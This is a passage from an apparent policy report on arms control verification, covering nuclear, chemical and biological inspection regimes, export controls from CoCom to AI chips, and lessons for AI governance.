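Seven inspections a year would have deterred cheating better than three, though neither number came close to making detection certain. Suppose 50 unexplained tremors occur in a year and five are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site, three visits have a 28% chance of catching at least one test and seven have a 55% chance. Good seismic data would have let inspectors choose better than at random, but they could also have missed evidence buried hundreds of metres down.

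Khrushchev said that inspection was a cover for spying. In his memoirs he wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, a reason much like the British Admiralty's in 1932. He also believed, apparently through a misunderstanding, that American officials had told his diplomats three visits would be enough. He complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three, and Washington had then asked for more. President Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators thought even seven visits were too few. The two sides never agreed on how large an area each visit would cover or what equipment inspectors could bring, which may have mattered as much as the number of visits.

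The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it provided for no inspections because each side could detect most violations from outside. It ended most radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. About 1,500 of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground, most of them after 1963.

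### Observation from outside

The 1963 treaty relied on what diplomats later called national technical means: the satellites, aircraft, seismometers and other instruments that a state operates for itself. American photographic satellites began returning film in 1960, and satellites built to detect nuclear explosions in space followed in 1963. In the strategic arms agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means and not to deliberately hide weapons from them.

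These methods eased the trade-off between transparency and security. Satellites were already passing overhead, so a government that accepted their use in a treaty gave its rival little new information. Seismology also improved when researchers found that explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with deep-travelling waves of similar strength. This made it possible to tell from abroad whether many tremors were explosions or earthquakes. But satellite images can't show what is inside a factory, and distant seismometers can still miss a small or muffled test.

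### The INF Treaty and reciprocal inspection

Soviet policy on inspectors changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed that other European states and their North American allies could inspect military activities on its territory. The INF Treaty of December 1987 went much further, allowing each side 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. In 1963 the Soviet Union had refused to accept seven visits a year. Under the treaty, American inspectors also lived outside the missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

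The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change. INF inspectors could visit only sites that the two sides had listed, whereas test ban inspectors could have been sent almost anywhere to investigate a tremor. The INF Treaty also abolished a whole class of missile, so finding a single banned missile after the deadline would prove a violation, much as Baruch had wanted the discovery of any unauthorised plant to prove one.

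Several things had changed since 1963. The Soviet Union now had a nuclear arsenal comparable to the American one, so inspections would no longer reveal a dangerous weakness. Satellites had already photographed most of the bases, and Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending. He and his colleagues had also come to doubt their generals' claims about what secrecy protected.

Once Moscow was willing to admit inspectors, Washington had to face the question Smith had left open in 1946, whether it could sincerely offer to open its own sites. It dropped its demand for visits "anytime, anywhere" after the armed services, intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers objected. The American objection was not hypocritical if the secrets were real, but it suggests that the earlier demand had partly relied on Soviet refusal, and that a government recognizes the drawbacks of inspection only when it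 expects to be inspected itself.

### The comprehensive test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that negotiators had left out of the 1963 treaty. A worldwide network of 321 stations records tremors, sounds in the ocean and air, and radioactive particles. All members receive the data.

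Any member may request an on-site inspection, citing the network's data or its own national technical means. During negotiations, the United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority voted to stop them, while China wanted to require two-thirds to vote in favour. The negotiators settled on requiring 30 votes from the 51-member executive council, which must decide within 96 hours. Inspectors should arrive within six days of the request and may search up to 1,000 square kilometres. They need a further vote to drill.

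The inspected state cannot refuse an approved visit, but under managed access it may restrict entry to sensitive sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. That total is 5% of the largest possible search area, so the exemption is much narrower than one for all military land. These terms address the old Soviet fear of roaming inspectors about as well as a treaty can, because a rival cannot send inspectors on suspicion alone and the host can still conceal what is unrelated to the inspection.

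The US Senate nevertheless rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against; approval needed 67. Most opponents argued that the monitoring was too weak rather than too intrusive. Very small or muffled tests might escape it, they said, and the 30-vote rule would let other states block an inspection. They also doubted that the United States could keep ageing warheads reliable without testing them. Supporters, including General Hugh Shelton, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that the United States had carried out more tests than any other country and had the best laboratories, so a ban would preserve its lead. They added that on-site inspections would become available only if the treaty took effect, and that a member could withdraw on six months' notice if its supreme interests were at risk.

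Later evidence has mostly favoured the supporters. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than one kiloton. For more than two decades after the vote, annual reviews of the American stockpile found no technical need for an explosive test. The opponents were right that the smallest tests may go undetected, and the two sides still disagree about how much a country could learn from such tests if it cheated.

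In 2026 the treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of carrying out a muffled test in June 2020, which China denied. The organisation that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. An on-site inspection might have helped settle the matter, but no state can request one until the treaty takes effect.

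### How far the nuclear analogy reaches

The problem of who gives up what first carries over to AI most directly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports Boudreaux's conclusion from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. A treaty that froze AI development while one country was well ahead would do this. So would one that made the trailing country disclose its computing power before the leader gave anything up.

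Boudreaux contrasts the Baruch Plan with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. AI may never produce a comparable balance. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, and they see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. If they are right, the parity that made inspection easier to accept in 1987 would be harder to reach and to keep.

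They also list differences that make AI harder to check. A country can detect another's nuclear tests and missile deployments without its help, and governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers of the day knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and had less directly opposed interests. They also caution that the 1940s are a single case, and that a few different decisions might have changed the outcome.

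The nuclear approach of controlling physical materials applies partly to AI. Advanced chips, like uranium, are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, so proposals to inspect data centres focus on them. But chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them. A trained model's weights can also leak and be copied, and Sastry and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, find no direct nuclear parallel for that.

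The amount of computing that a dangerous model requires also changes over time. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide cap on the computing used to train a model, drawing partly on nuclear non-proliferation. They acknowledge that better algorithms would soon make any fixed cap too generous, and suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly. A government that joined would accept a limit that outsiders could later tighten, so it might object on sovereignty grounds even if it had no secrets to protect.

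## Chemical and biological weapons inspection

Chemical and biological weapons are harder to inspect for than the missiles that INF inspectors looked for. Missiles have no use in ordinary industry, but the equipment that makes chemical and biological weapons also makes pesticides, medicines and vaccines. Between 1984 and 2001 governments negotiated inspection systems for both kinds of weapon. In both negotiations the United States came to worry that inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets. It accepted a compromise on chemical weapons but rejected one on biological weapons, and the treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspectors.

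### From "anytime, anywhere" to negotiated access

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but let states make and store them. On 18 April 1984, US Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would ban the weapons altogether. It relied on challenge inspections, in which one member could demand to visit any site in another member's territory at any time, and the other member could not refuse. Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* that the proposal shocked other governments, because states then monitored arms control agreements only with their own satellites and other intelligence. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union immediately dismissed the draft, but the draft became the basis for the talks.

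On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister told the same conference that his government accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. Two months later, officials showed foreign delegates Soviet chemical munitions at the Shikhany military base. The Federation of American Scientists noted with some surprise that by December Moscow had agreed to all the main parts of the American verification plan.

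Washington now faced the same problem as in that year's INF talks. Its offer would let inspectors into American nuclear, intelligence and stealth aircraft sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The administration spent years reviewing how far inspections should go. In May 1991 the arms control scholar Elisa Harris told The Christian Science Monitor, in *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, that challenge inspection was the main issue still open. Other countries had also been unenthusiastic about "anywhere, anytime" inspections.

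On 15 July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan jointly proposed a system in which the host could negotiate what inspectors saw. Ten days later a member of the British parliament asked about inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The minister replied that "intrusive challenge inspections" remained essential (Hansard, 1991), which was a noticeably weaker commitment than the one the member had asked about.

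Britain had been testing the alternative at its own secret sites since the late 1980s. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker (2002) reports the lessons that John Walker, a Foreign Office official, drew from these trials. The main lesson was that no building is too sensitive to allow some form of access if the staff prepare carefully. Walker also learned that inspectors grew suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful. At least seven other countries, including the United States, India and Pakistan, ran trials. They all used teams of about ten people, although a large military or industrial site might need many more.

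Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, 130 countries signed it in January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997.

### How a challenge inspection works

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects sites that members have declared. Challenge inspections are for cases where a member may have hidden something. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lets any member request one at any place under another member's control. The requesting state must name the suspected violation and supply the information behind its suspicion.

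A request for an inspection goes to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The council has 12 hours to block the inspection, which requires three-quarters of all its members, or 31, to find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote. Under the test ban treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if members vote for it, so a suspected state needs many more allies to block a chemical weapons inspection than a test ban one.

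The treaty's Verification Annex, in the same website's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable:

| Time, counted from the team's arrival in the country | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | The director-general tells the host which site the team will visit |
| Within 12 hours | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
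| Within 36 hours | The host brings the team to the boundary |
| Within 108 hours | The host gives the team access inside |

The inspection boundary must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The host may propose a different boundary, but that boundary must enclose the whole area the requesting state asked for. If the two sides don't agree within 72 hours of the team reaching the site, the host's boundary applies. The host must still provide access inside the original boundary, so it can't use the dispute to exclude a suspicious building.

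A host can have five days between the first warning and inspectors going inside, which is long enough to move or destroy a lot of evidence. To make this harder, the team photographs the exits and checks departing vehicles once it reaches the boundary, though it may not search people or their private cars. It can also sample air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary, and traces of chemical agents can survive a clean-up.

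Under managed access, which begins inside the boundary, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches. It may take measures to protect national security as long as it doesn't use them to hide a violation. Staff can put away sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment. They can also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products. This lets an inspector learn whether nerve agent is present without learning the formula for a new pesticide or rocket fuel.

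Whenever the host conceals something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the object is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The host may also limit how many buildings or rooms the inspectors enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the team may enter five. If the team chooses at random, it has a 25% chance of entering a building with evidence of a violation when there is only one such building, and a 60% chance when there are three. This lets an honest host keep 15 buildings closed, but a host that is cheating can't predict the choice, so it has to clear all 20 of evidence.

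The inspection may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. The final report goes to every member and assesses how well the host cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the request was an abuse. If the request was an abuse, the Council may charge the requesting state part of the cost.

### The American exemptions

These rules were not enough for the US Senate, which wanted inspections to be restricted at home but forceful abroad. It approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions (Clinton, 1997, *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*). One condition bars any sample collected in the United States from going to a foreign laboratory (U.S. Senate, 1997). Another requires the president to seek a challenge inspection urgently when persuasive evidence shows that another member is violating the treaty in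 a way that threatens American security.

Congress went further in the October 1998 law that put the treaty into effect. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the country after determining that it "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Without consent to a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Congress also wrote the ban on exporting samples into the U.S. Code. According to Smithson, officials and industry had informally agreed that plants should count mixtures containing more than 30% of certain lower-risk chemicals, but the law raised the threshold to 80%, a less conspicuous exemption that meant fewer plants had to declare their work.

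The treaty acknowledges constitutional limits on searches, which gives the warrant rule some support, but it gives none to the president's power to refuse inspections. Article IX lets a host protect secrets during an inspection but not turn inspectors away, and the treaty forbids reservations to its articles. The United States therefore remained bound by international law to accept inspections that its own law allowed the president to refuse.

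The US president's power to refuse chemical weapons inspections takes the national security objection too far. It covers every facility in the country, requires only a possible threat, and ignores the protection that managed access already provides. Some Clinton administration officials defended it as standard wording for dealing with frivolous requests, but the Executive Council can already stop those. Some said no president would ever use it, but Senator Pete Domenici pointed out that even an exemption nobody meant to use would invite other countries to copy it.

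The sample ban addressed a more definite risk, since a foreign laboratory could test for more than the treaty allows. It also weakened the inspectors, because their field equipment had an incomplete library of chemicals for comparison. American officials suggested donating a mobile laboratory, but Smithson thought other members would not approve it and would distrust an American laboratory's tests of American samples.

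In February 1989 the United States held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant to work out routine checks that would not seriously disrupt business. The chemical industry's main trade association later called the demands of the Chemical Weapons Convention "reasonable and acceptable".

Other governments soon followed the American example. Two told José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, that they would copy the sample ban. Governments also copied American practice in routine inspections. American officials refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, saying it was unsafe, but privately conceded that the weights would show errors in the American declaration. India then resisted the use of weighing equipment, and Russia and South Korea repeated, almost word for word, the American reasons for limiting samples from their munitions.

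Smithson wrote only two years after the treaty took effect and relied partly on anonymous interviews, so her evidence shows how the imitation began but not how much lasting damage it did. The treaty has since achieved much of what its drafters wanted. In July 2023, under OPCW supervision, the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons that members had declared. Routine inspections made that possible. Challenge inspections were supposed to deal with undeclared weapons, which are the harder problem.

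### Why no state has requested one

No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection.

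Tucker lists several reasons why states hold back from requesting inspections. A request is a serious political step, it may reveal how the requesting state got its information, and the accused state may retaliate with a request of its own. The American exemptions probably added to this reluctance, since a government that might refuse inspectors is in a weak position to request inspections elsewhere, but the other reasons would have existed without them.

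A week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the allies should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and that one of the targets was a questionable choice. An inspection would have tested the intelligence before anyone acted on it, though Syria could have used the days before access to remove evidence.

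Governments have preferred to ask the OPCW for missions designed for a particular case rather than challenge inspections, which are meant to work even when the host would rather not cooperate. The OPCW has carried out these tailored missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom, but they depend heavily on the host. For example, it postponed a visit to a Syrian military base in 2025 because nobody could guarantee its staff's safety. They went in late January 2026, after Syria had supplied the information they needed (OPCW, 2026).

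The disuse of challenge inspections has also left gaps in practical preparation. In May 2025, 51 members had still not told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter their country, and 107 had no record of the radio frequencies the team could use. Managed access has worked well in exercises, but nobody has tried it in a challenge inspection of a state with something to hide.

### The biological weapons protocol

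The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian research organisation called Biopreparat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. In 1995, members of the convention began negotiating an additional agreement, called a protocol, to help them check compliance.

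By 2001 the talks' chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed wording into a 218-page compromise. Members would have declared their research on protection against biological attack, along with certain other facilities, such as those that handled listed dangerous agents. Inspectors from a new international organisation would have made regular "transparency visits" to randomly selected declared sites. Members could also have requested investigations, and the draft included safeguards for secrets much like those in the chemical treaty.

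On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. His main reasons, printed in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), were that the system would detect little, endanger biodefence and expose trade secrets.

Mahley based his argument about detection on a contrast between chemical and biological weapons. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of recognisable plants make them. Governments can list all these plants, and an unlisted one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do some weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, and said the number changed often. Members would declare an almost random fraction of such sites,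 and inspectors would visit a random fraction of those. Most visits would be to countries with large biotechnology industries, which he considered the least likely to cheat.

Suppose a hypothetical country has 10,000 capable facilities and declares 200 of them, and inspectors visit ten of the declared sites each year. If one facility secretly makes weapons and is no more likely than the others to be on the list, inspectors have a one in 1,000 chance of visiting it in a given year. Declarations would not have been random, though, because the draft singled out some of the riskiest work. If the secret facility were certain to be on the list, the chance would rise to one in 20. Inspectors who visited it might still find nothing.

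Biodefence produced a more direct conflict because the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks and feared that declarations would show an enemy which attacks it was preparing to defend against. Mahley said that narrow declarations would let a cheating country conceal a great deal, but that declarations broad enough to prevent this would create an "unbearable" risk to legitimate secrets.

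The commercial argument was that a visitor might infer business secrets from a plant. Its capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment can reveal how the company keeps its costs down. Mahley argued that a company would have to hide so much that rivals could accuse it of hiding weapons work.

Some of his other objections had little to do with secrecy. Several delegations wanted protocol members to give up separate export controls on biological materials, which the United States refused to do. He also said the draft did not meet constitutional requirements for Senate approval.

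### The defenders' reply and the evidence

European governments and many arms control specialists supported the draft and answered that nobody had expected it to guarantee detection. They argued that it would give governments a legal way to investigate a suspicious site. A government that cheated would have to either declare the site, which might bring a visit, or conceal it, which would itself be a violation. They also complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening provisions that the United States now called too weak. Mahley acknowledged that the draft contained elements his government had demanded, but said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced reliable information.

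Countries including Britain, Brazil, Canada and the Netherlands held trial visits to vaccine plants and other biological sites in the 1990s. The organisers generally reported that hosts could protect commercial secrets with preparation and negotiated access. This is good evidence against the claim that any visit would expose trade secrets. The visits showed little about whether inspectors could detect a weapons programme, because the hosts were cooperating and had no weapons to hide.

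Iraq provides better evidence on detection. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors there had far greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone. They visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory, which Iraq presented as an animal feed plant, but the visits alone did not prove its purpose. Iraq admitted making biological agents only in 1995, after inspectors had traced imports of far more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals needed. It admitted putting the agents into weapons after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August and inspectors received about half a million pages of documents from a chicken farm.

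Al Hakam supports Mahley's view that an occasional visit would miss a carefully disguised factory. But it also shows that inspectors can uncover a programme if they can compare what they see with purchasing records and return with more questions.

American concern for biodefence secrets was real. In September 2001 the public learned that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ production plant made from commercially available parts. Officials described both as defensive projects to understand the threat. Some arms control specialists thought the bomb might breach the convention, which also bans equipment designed to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes. Declarations could therefore have raised embarrassing questions for the United States as well as endangering it, and the need for secrecy on security grounds doesn't justify avoiding those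 questions.

The United States said it still supported the ban itself. At a press conference on the day of the rejection (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001), Mahley said that all 143 members remained bound by it. He had promised new ideas for strengthening the convention, but negotiations on a protocol never resumed.

### Why the outcomes differed

Of the five questions to ask of a security claim, the one about narrower exemptions best explains why the outcomes differed for chemical and biological weapons. In both cases the United States could name secrets that inspectors might see. For chemical weapons, negotiators could protect those secrets and still leave inspectors a useful test, because whether a sample contains a listed agent or its residue is a yes-or-no question.

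Biology has no equally simple test. A biodefence laboratory may lawfully keep anthrax, and a vaccine company may lawfully grow dangerous bacteria. The convention bans biological agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so inspectors have to judge what the work is for. They would need research plans, production records and perhaps the identity of particular strains, which is the information a laboratory or company most wants to protect. Any safeguard that keeps this information confidential therefore also withholds evidence the inspectors need.

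The difference is not absolute, because opponents had made much the same argument about detection against the chemical treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* said that inspectors could not catch determined violators because so many of the relevant chemicals have peaceful uses. The Senate approved that treaty anyway. Politics also mattered, since a new administration that was more sceptical of arms control treaties had taken office in January 2001. But Mahley said that American concerns went back to the start of the talks, which suggests that the change of government affected the firmness of Washington's refusal more than the reasons for it.

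Mahley also weighed the risk to secrets against the benefits of inspection. A small risk may be worth taking for a system that catches cheats but not for one that catches almost nobody, so his security claim depended on his low estimate of detection. His claim that no modification could help was his weakest, because trial visits had shown that modified access could protect at least commercial secrets.

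### The 2025 proposal for AI verification

In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with verification among its subjects. The group works by consensus.

The United States then appeared to change course. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons ban "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025), he planned to meet other leaders about the effort and hoped that the UN would play a constructive role.

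Trump did not explain what information the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) noted that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and said little of substance, after more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to spend less time analysing the details and make use of the political opening. Members can revive talks on verification without an American design, but they can't judge whether a system would protect secrets until they know what information it needs.

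AI could help address Mahley's argument about the number of facilities. Software can search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for far more facilities than a small inspectorate could visit, and it might detect a pattern like Iraq's imports of growth medium. If it used only public information, it would add little risk of exposing secrets, although governments might object to having the results combined. A system that read laboratories' internal records would detect more, but it would revive the 2001 objections about biodefence and trade secrets.

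States would also find it hard to trust the system without knowing who had trained it and whether its operator could hide a suspicious result or invent one. Joint control would be the obvious answer, but a month after the speech the United States issued a statement rejecting centralised control of AI. The two positions don't contradict each other, because using AI to check a weapons ban is different from regulating AI. Joint control would still require the United States to accept some shared authority over at least this system.

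Even an accurate system would leave work for human inspectors. Suppose it examines 20,000 facilities, two of which are making weapons. If it flags 90% of the facilities making weapons and only 1% of the others, it will produce about 200 false alarms and probably one or two correct ones. Inspectors would then have to visit the flagged facilities to tell them apart, under rules that the host governments would accept.

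## Export controls from CoCom to AI chips and models

In the talks on biological weapons, the United States refused to give up its separate export controls. An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, and the government issuing the licence decides which buyers are too dangerous to supply. Foreign buyers bear much of the burden but usually have no say. Governments tend to guard this power closely, but for more than forty years during the Cold War, Western governments shared it and could overrule one another.

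### CoCom and the shared veto

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, started work in Paris in January 1950, shortly after the United States and its European allies agreed to create it. It was not based on a treaty, and its members rarely discussed it in public. By 1989 it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods, and each member enforced the lists through its own laws.

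A company that wanted to sell a listed machine to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, which any single member could block. A government could decide alone only for the least sensitive goods. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States refused to agree to further exceptions for Soviet buyers, so European and Japanese exporters could no longer get them either.

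The allies put up with this because they feared the same enemy and relied on the United States for their defence. The United States also pressured them with a 1951 law threatening to cut off aid to countries that supplied the Soviet bloc with strategic goods.

European governments did not accept American control over goods outside CoCom's common lists. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline by extending American controls to the foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. Britain and France told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the measures that November. American officials had argued that gas sales would help to pay for Soviet weapons, but the same administration was selling the Soviet Union grain. The European governments objected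 on grounds of sovereignty, because they had agreed to a system in which every member had a veto and Washington was now claiming a veto that only it held.

The veto also depended on exporters describing their goods honestly. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had described the equipment to Japanese officials as a simpler model, so the committee never considered the sale. When the sale became public in 1987, American officials said it had made Soviet submarines much harder to track, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the sale. Congress imposed trade sanctions on both companies.

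### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members closed it on 31 March 1994. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia and its former allies wanted Western technology and a place in Western institutions. The United States still wanted to keep weapons and dual-use goods from Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but other governments would not commit to a shared list of enemies. Without such a list, they saw little reason to let the United States go on blocking their sales.

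In 1996, 33 states launched CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members share control lists, but each decides which exports to license, a principle known as national discretion. A member that refuses to license a sensitive export informs the others. If another member then approves essentially the same sale, it must report that too, but the others cannot block the sale.

Because each member decides its own export licences, individual licensing decisions don't raise the sovereignty objection, but changes to the lists still need the consensus of all 42 members. Russia has been a member from the start, and China has never joined. Western governments have imposed sweeping export controls on Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Russia can still block new entries to the lists, and Western officials say it has often done so.

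Like-minded states have responded by adopting matching controls outside the arrangement. In 2023, after long American lobbying, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines. In 2024 Britain, France, Canada and several others introduced near-identical controls on quantum computers, and the United States waived some of its licence requirements for countries that had done the same. This approach works where a few friendly countries make the goods. No country has a veto, and any can drop out without breaking a promise.

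### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. At the start of the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a State Department licence and in practice the approval of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the limit capped the work an eavesdropper would have to do.

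In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes:

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

The exportable encryption products gave foreign customers little protection from a competent criminal, let alone a government. American companies could sell 128-bit products at home, but many did not want to maintain two versions, so the export limit also weakened the encryption Americans used.

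The agencies had a serious case for export controls. Allied codebreaking had helped to win the Second World War, and the NSA's work depended on reading ordinary traffic in bulk. Its officials knew that a determined foreign government could obtain good encryption. But even imperfect controls could delay the day when every browser, telephone and email program encrypted everything automatically. The NSA wanted that delay because most targets, including many terrorists and minor officials, used whatever came with their equipment. The FBI added that investigators with a valid warrant would intercept communications they could not decipher.

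The supply of foreign products undermined the claim. In 1999, researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. The German company Brokat sold banks software that added 128-bit protection to the weak export versions of American browsers. The controls also covered source code on a disk but not in a printed book, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages and rebuilt the encryption program PGP from them.

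In 1996, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed encryption policy. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members held security clearances and received secret briefings. Those 13 concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without the classified material, which weakened any objection from the agencies that outsiders did not know what interception was worth. The full committee recommended loosening the controls.

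As a first compromise, the Clinton administration let companies export 56-bit encryption products from the end of 1996 if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. Foreign customers did not want encryption that American officials could unlock, and the compromise failed. In January 2000 the administration let companies export retail products of any key length to most of the world after a single technical review, but it still banned exports to embargoed countries.

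The NSA did lose easy access to a great deal of traffic, and it turned to other means. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a costly programme to defeat or weaken commercial encryption. The controls also did lasting harm to security. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak export-grade keys of the 1990s.

The encryption rules responded to a real danger but extended the security claim too far. They covered encryption used by banks and shoppers as well as spies, and foreign firms could supply what American firms could not. Relaxing the rules did not establish that code lies beyond export law. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* concludes from the lawsuits of that decade that governments can control intangible code.

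### Chip controls since 2022

Advanced AI chips are much harder to replace than encryption software. A few companies design the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC relies on machines that only a few firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States can build. A government that controls part of this supply chain can keep a rival from getting chips or equipment that are hard to buy elsewhere.

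On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and tools for making advanced chips, to China. It would normally refuse these licences. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. In 1982 Europeans had resisted similar American controls on goods made outside the United States.

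| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips |
| October 2023 | BIS dropped the link-speed condition, because Nvidia had met it with a slower-linked version for China |
| January 2025 | The diffusion rule extended licensing worldwide and covered model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration said it would not enforce the diffusion rule |
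| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from weaker chips sold to China |
| January 2026 | BIS began considering sales of the stronger H200 chip to China case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricted remote access and formally removed most of the diffusion rule |

The diffusion rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after its announced end. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) attributes the retreat partly to protests from industry and American allies.

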